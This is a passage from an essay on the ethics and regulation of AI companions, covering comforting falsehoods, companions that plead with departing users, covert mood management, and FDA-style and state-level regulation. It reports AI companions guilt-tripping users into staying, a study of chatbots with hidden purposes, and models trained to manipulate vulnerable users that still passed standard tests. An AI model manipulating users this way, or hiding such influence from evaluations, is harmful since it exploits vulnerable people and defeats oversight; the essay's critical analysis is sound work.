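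The case is harder if he asks whether his brother forgave him for an old quarrel. A friend might say "of course he did" without knowing, and we would consider that kind. A chatbot has even less evidence, and it has no friendship to express. It could instead point to something he has told it, such as that his brother asked him to be best man after the quarrel. If he has mentioned nothing like that, it should say that it doesn't know, even though a lie would help him sleep.

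### "I missed you"

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants deleted her AI companion after an exam because she no longer needed it. When she logged back in several years later, it told her it had missed her. Taken literally, this was almost certainly false, because nothing had been happening in the meantime that could count as missing her.

Some users don't take a companion's words literally. A man in the same study said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he felt "deeply, deeply moved" when she said she wished she could cook for him. Someone who has chosen to take part in a romance can enjoy "I missed you" as a line in a story while knowing that it is one. If an app sends the same words as a notification to someone who has stayed away for a week, though, they serve mainly to bring her back, and they work best if she half believes them.

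Companies also can't always excuse the line by saying that everyone knows it is fiction. Another participant's companion told her that its existence was not something she needed to believe in but "simply the truth." But the case remains hard when the app is honest and the user still half believes the story, because we can't easily tell how seriously she takes it, and she may not know herself.

### Guilt at a goodbye

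A companion that tells a departing user "I exist solely for you, remember?" fails nearly every test that separates support from manipulation. The companion doesn't need the user, and its plea serves the company and makes leaving harder. Harvard describes companions as seeming to need care as well as provide it, which is why an ordinary goodbye can feel like abandoning someone.

The plea may well work on her even if she knows how it works, since people were polite to Jessie even though they knew it was software. Her knowing doesn't excuse the plea, just as Janice's knowing what her father was doing didn't excuse him. It also matters little that the plea kept people in the experiment only about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye, because someone who tries to make a friend feel guilty and fails has still treated that friend badly.

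A user who asks for a jealous character may enjoy the drama, and within the story the character can plead with her as much as she likes. But when she says that she herself has to go to bed, the app should let her go. Designers should be able to ensure this in most cases by having the companion drop the role whenever the user's own plans are at stake.

### A feed that hides sad posts on request

A woman who has had a miscarriage asks a social media app to hide sad posts for a month. She wants the change, knows how it works, and can turn the filter off. The worry is that she may be unable to respond to bad news. If a close friend's father dies, she may not find out, and the friend may think she doesn't care. She also might not benefit, since a filter for toxic posts seems to have made people lonelier in one trial.

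That would make the filter unwise, but not manipulative. People are entitled to make poor decisions about what they read, as they are about what they drink. The app could reduce the risk by showing how many posts it has hidden and which friends wrote them. The filter would become manipulative if the company noticed that she was scrolling longer and quietly kept it on after the month ended.

### Covert soothing for the user's own good

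The hardest case is a chatbot that calms people purely for their benefit but doesn't tell them it is doing so. Suppose it detects from a man's messages that he is panicking about his debts. It writes more slowly and gently, and explains the repayment plan before it mentions that he could end up in court. Everything it says is true and he can leave whenever he likes, but he doesn't know that it is managing his mood.

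Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether an AI system may use a calm tone to influence a frightened man without his knowledge. Susser and colleagues would have reason to object if this hidden influence subverts his decision. Noggle would probably approve, provided the designers want his fear to match his situation. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether the tone is meant to help him understand his options or just to stop him panicking.

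*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) suggests separating whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends partly on how vulnerable the person is, whether the effect can be reversed and who has more power. In the paper's study, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. For some, the chatbot had a hidden harmful purpose, and for others a hidden purpose that was meant to be good for them. Existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics did not predict how far people's beliefs moved. So a company that finds no recognisable tricks in its chatbot's soothing replies can't assume that they don't affect people's judgement.

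A company can't justify giving a chatbot a calming tone just by saying that the chatbot has to use some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A calming tone is kinder than that, but the company still needs a better reason for choosing it.

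Permission would be a better defence. The chatbot could ask users in advance whether it may adjust its tone when they seem distressed, and most would probably agree. Permission to be gentle would not cover leaving out the court date, because the user needs to know about it however he feels. But many people would agree without reading the question, much as Facebook's users accepted its data policy, and someone who is already panicking is in no state to discuss settings. In an emergency, it seems right to calm him first and explain afterwards. The next day, the chatbot could tell him what it had done and ask whether he minded. His answer would still be useful, even though the chatbot would have helped to produce the mood he was in when he gave it.

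## Should AI companions be regulated as psychiatric drugs are?

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug for frightened people, but it can change its chatbot to calm frightened users without asking a regulator. The change may reach millions of people the same day. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that the country should treat the two more alike. It says that a drug takes about nine years to reach the market and a medical device about seven, while companies can release information technology with very little oversight.

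Brookings warns that AI companions lack safeguards for people in crisis, have addictive features such as flattery and declarations of love, and may replace real friendships. It argues that treating companions as a public health matter would justify removing the addictive features and barring minors, as the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would do.

These measures are closer to the rules for alcohol and tobacco than to those for psychiatric drugs. The FDA has approved Prozac for depressed children as young as eight, and it accepts drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are greater. Brookings says almost nothing about the benefits of companions. Its argument is also mainly about children, so it doesn't settle how to regulate companions for adults, such as a lonely man of fifty. A government could still adopt some parts of drug regulation for adults' companions without the rest.

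### Trials before sale

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to show in trials that the drug works for a particular condition and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Makers of AI companions don't have to show either. If they did, an app that promised to cure loneliness would probably fail, because in trials so far, AI companions have relieved loneliness only briefly.

The main difficulty is that companions keep changing. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in 2026, so a nine-year approval process that began with its release would have ended in 2033. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research organisation, told the committee that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an agency with so few resources. Two speakers from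 MIT at the meeting wanted companies to give independent researchers continuing access to their models, so that the researchers could, for example, simulate a crisis and see how the chatbot responds.

The FDA is considering a process more like a doctor's training than drug approval. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the idea, which comes from a discussion paper the agency released in August 2026. A model would take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, show that it performs well with real or simulated patients, and take further tests once it was on sale. The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz says it has been reluctant to make this trade. An exam may tell us less about a chatbot than about a doctor. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to manipulate vulnerable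 users often did no worse than before on standard tests.

A drug trial also needs a fixed dose. Twenty milligrams of paroxetine is the same amount for everyone, but a companion's dose could mean the hours someone spends with it, how affectionate it is or how often it sends the first message. Users can change much of this themselves. Researchers can fix the level of friendliness, as Kirk and colleagues did, but attachment in their trial peaked at a middle level. A regulator who ordered a company to make a very affectionate companion half as affectionate might therefore make people more attached to it.

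It would be more practical to test important features than every version. Before making a companion much warmer, a large company could randomly give the change to a few thousand willing users for a month and compare them with users who kept the old version. The trial by Kirk and colleagues was about that size, so this is clearly possible, although small companies might not be able to afford it. (This suggestion goes beyond anything the trial itself tested.)

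### Approved uses

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and the manufacturer generally may not promote it for others. But doctors may prescribe it for other uses, which is called off-label prescribing. A doctor could legally prescribe Larry fluoxetine to help him sell cars, though the FDA has never approved it for that. Drug regulation has therefore never settled whether enhancement is a legitimate use of medicine. It leaves that decision to doctors and patients, who get little guidance, as Rangel and Bjorklund's disagreement about why Larry should not have the drug shows.

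Using ChatGPT for comfort resembles using a drug off-label, since OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, but no doctor is involved. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's committee that products fall into a grey area when companies market them for one purpose and people use them for their mental health.

Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot can depend on what its maker says about it. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company, describes guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026. Under that guidance, a company may claim that a low-risk wellness product helps with stress, but if it claims that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder, the product no longer qualifies as a wellness product.

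Zuckerman thinks this distinction is flawed, because a vulnerable person can go quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, whose company Slingshot AI makes a support app called Ash, told the committee that wellness products can stay low-risk under the existing rules. He said Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. Hull may be right about most users, but a disclaimer does little for someone who becomes suicidal.

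### Labels and prescriptions

The FDA asked an advisory committee to imagine a chatbot that a doctor prescribes for depression. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists what members wanted on its label, including a warning about overuse, advice for a crisis and an explanation of how researchers had shown that it works. A similar label would suit ordinary companion apps. It could tell users that the app may ease loneliness for an evening, but that trials haven't found a lasting benefit. Such a label would cost little and would let users decide for themselves.

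Labels have limits, however. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person.

Requiring a prescription makes much less sense for a companion. Doctors prescribe for a diagnosis, and loneliness is not one, so they would have to turn most lonely people away or treat loneliness as an illness, which would be another case of Kramer's diagnostic bracket creep. The FDA's committee also considered selling its hypothetical chatbot without a prescription to people who merely felt sad. Its members were more comfortable with this use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, but they still wanted long trials by independent researchers.

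A prescription rule would also take support away from people who can't easily replace it. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in north-east China whose children have their own lives. Her AI speaker doesn't get impatient when she forgets an answer and asks again. Requiring her to get a psychiatrist's permission to talk to it would be absurd.

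### Monitoring and withdrawal

Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, because a trial with a few hundred people can easily miss rare ones. This part of drug regulation would suit AI best, since a companion may be quite different a year after its release. Miguel Amador, who works for a health technology company, told the FDA's committee that independent bodies should help with monitoring. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later.

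Waiting for complaints would not be enough. Many people could tell that something was wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but someone who gradually stops confiding in a sister has nothing obvious to report. Companies would have to ask a random sample of users about their friendships as well as their mood. They would also need permission to study users' conversations, because the most useful ones would be very private.

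The FDA can take an unsafe drug off the market. A regulator needs the same power over AI companions, but using it abruptly would hurt people who had grown attached, as Replika's overnight change hurt its users. Unless an app is putting lives at risk, its users should get some warning and time to say goodbye, much as patients taper off an SSRI.

### Cost and free speech

Some people think even a lighter version of drug regulation would cost too much. The head of one small software company told the FDA's committee that firms like his already struggle with the expense and unpredictability of the process. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that build these tools, but its point about delay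 is fair, and it accepts that rules can also be too weak. High costs could also leave the market to the largest companies, whose mistakes affect the most people.

Free expression is a more serious objection, which doesn't arise for fluoxetine. A companion works through words, and requiring government approval before adults could read them would be something like licensing novels. American courts haven't settled how far this argument goes. In a Florida case about a teenager who killed himself after intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, the judge declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, before a final ruling (Figueroa, 2026, *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*).

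The objection is weaker against rules about what a company does than against rules about which ideas a chatbot may express. For example, a rule that an app must close when the user asks does not censor anyone.

Approval could even protect companies. Abrams pointed out that once the FDA authorises a chatbot that works without a clinician, its maker may use the authorisation as a defence when injured people seek compensation.

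### Software that is already a treatment

The FDA already regulates some software as treatment. In March 2024, it cleared Rejoyn, an app for adults with depression who are taking an antidepressant. The FDA's clearance documents (2024) show that patients need a prescription. Over six weeks, they do 18 memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and 18 short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The lessons stay available for another four weeks, but there are no new ones.

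In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 386 people to either Rejoyn or a sham app with memory exercises about shapes. Depression scores fell by 8.78 points with Rejoyn and 6.66 with the sham, on a scale that runs to 60. That difference of 2.12 points was statistically significant. But the main analysis, which the researchers had chosen in advance, left out people who hadn't completed a session or a later assessment. In that analysis, the difference was 1.78 points and narrowly missed significance. The FDA still cleared Rejoyn as substantially equivalent to an earlier app, reSET, which treats addiction. So the FDA can clear an app even when the main result of its trial isn't statistically significant.

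Rejoyn shows that designers can give software a fixed dose. It ends after a set number of sessions, whereas a companion is always available for another conversation. But Rejoyn isn't a chatbot, and its content doesn't vary between patients the way a chatbot's replies do.

The FDA has been slower to decide about generative AI, which writes new replies. When its committee met in November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The chair said the meeting would not cover widely available chatbots. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had still not authorised a generative AI device for any purpose, and that commercial chatbots remained outside its remit. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the August discussion paper is not guidance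 and changes no policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

The FDA is letting one AI therapist treat patients before authorising it. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute phone sessions in which an AI voice gives cognitive behavioural therapy to people with significant depression or anxiety. The patients are on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Clinicians review the sessions and can take over. Limbic will collect data on safety and results while it treats people, whereas a drug company usually has to collect such data before its drug is authorised. This is easier to defend when clinicians supervise the service than it would be for an unsupervised companion.

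### Laws on companions and manipulation

While the FDA considers what to do, other authorities have passed laws of their own.

| Law | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | February 2025 | AI systems may not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they must review any treatment plan that AI produces |
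| New York law on AI companions | November 2025 | Companions must remind users every three hours that they are not human, and companies must have a plan for suicidal users |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Companions must say they are AI if users could be misled, and companies must have a plan for suicidal users and protect minors |
| China's rules on emotional AI services | July 2026 | Companies must respond to distress and signs of dependence, remind users of the time after two hours, and let them leave at once |

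However manipulation is defined, the EU ban covers it only when the harm is significant. The ban applies to a technique's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can't avoid it just by saying that it meant well. A companion that pleads with a user to stay for another minute is manipulating her, but this would probably still be legal unless it led to significant harm.

Illinois's law mainly targets unqualified treatment and is the closest of the five to a prescription system. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, an opinion piece, says therapists may use AI for tasks like scheduling and record-keeping. The law appears to ban products that companies market as standalone therapy, and some companies have blocked users in Illinois. But most people who confide in AI use a general chatbot at home and never call it therapy, so the law hardly affects them.

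New York's and California's laws on AI companions aim to prevent deception and suicide. New York's definition of a companion includes remembering a user's history and asking unprompted questions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition omits these features, which makes it slightly broader. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets people sue if a company's failure to comply injures them. An earlier draft would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting, but legislators removed this provision, which dealt most directly with dependence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that from July 2027, companies will have to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law may change before then, since LegiScan's *CA SB300* shows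 that a bill to amend it was before an Assembly committee in July 2026.

Only China's rules directly target dependence. According to Yang, writing in the state-run *Beijing Review*, when a user seems addicted, an app must show a noticeable alert that its content is AI-generated. This probably won't help much, because most users already know that. A much better rule requires the service to end the conversation when a user asks to stop, and forbids the company to keep her talking. That would rule out almost everything Jessie said in reply to a goodbye in De Freitas's experiment, except for saying goodbye back.

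The Chinese rules have already had a large effect. Yang reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major AI platforms, have suspended features that let users create romantic partners or imitations of dead relatives. This may protect some people, but others will have lost a companion they valued.

None of the five laws targets mood change as such. This seems right, because a law against changing people's moods would also cover comedies and sympathetic friends. But a companion can therefore comply with all five while making someone more content with a bad life, as long as it is honest about being software, handles emergencies properly and lets the user leave.

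### General assistants

Shi and colleagues argue that laws about companion apps don't cover most of the emotional support that people get from AI. This support often begins by accident in a general assistant, as it did for the worker with the tense email. The Elon survey, in which ten times as many people had used ChatGPT as Character.AI, supports their argument. China's rules, for example, exclude work assistance, so they may not protect that worker even if she comes to confide in the assistant every evening.

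California's law is less vulnerable to this criticism. Shi and colleagues accept that its definition is fairly broad but want it to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beyond doubt. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* quotes an exemption for bots that people use "only" for purposes such as customer service and productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so OpenAI would find it hard to rely on that exemption. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* also says that a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether it counts as a companion, unless an exemption applies. A court could therefore apply the law as written to general assistants.

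The makers of general assistants can also face lawsuits, and US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. But a lawsuit usually follows an alleged harm, whereas a drug trial is meant to find problems before a product goes on sale.

Figueroa would use consumer law to ban one kind of deception, undisclosed advertising in conversations with companions, because people who think they are confiding in a friend don't expect a sales pitch. If a companion consoles a woman after a break-up and recommends a brand of wine, she should know whether the maker paid for the suggestion. This rule would be easy to justify for general assistants too, and it doesn't require anyone to measure users' moods.

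Shi and colleagues are more worried about slow changes that no single conversation reveals. They want regulators to stop companies from using emotional conversations to increase engagement, and to require chatbots to encourage users to discuss their problems with friends or relatives too. Both proposals are sensible. Shi and colleagues would also limit what a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, since memory can strengthen attachment. The evidence for this limit is weaker, because memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The limit would also be unkind to a bereaved man who had to explain every night that his brother has died.

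Finally, they want independent auditors to check whether heavy use of AI for emotional support is associated with rising loneliness or less human contact. Like earlier surveys, such an audit could fail to show whether chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people may simply use them more. A company could learn more by having its chatbot suggest to randomly chosen users that they ring a friend, then asking all users a month later how many friends they had rung.
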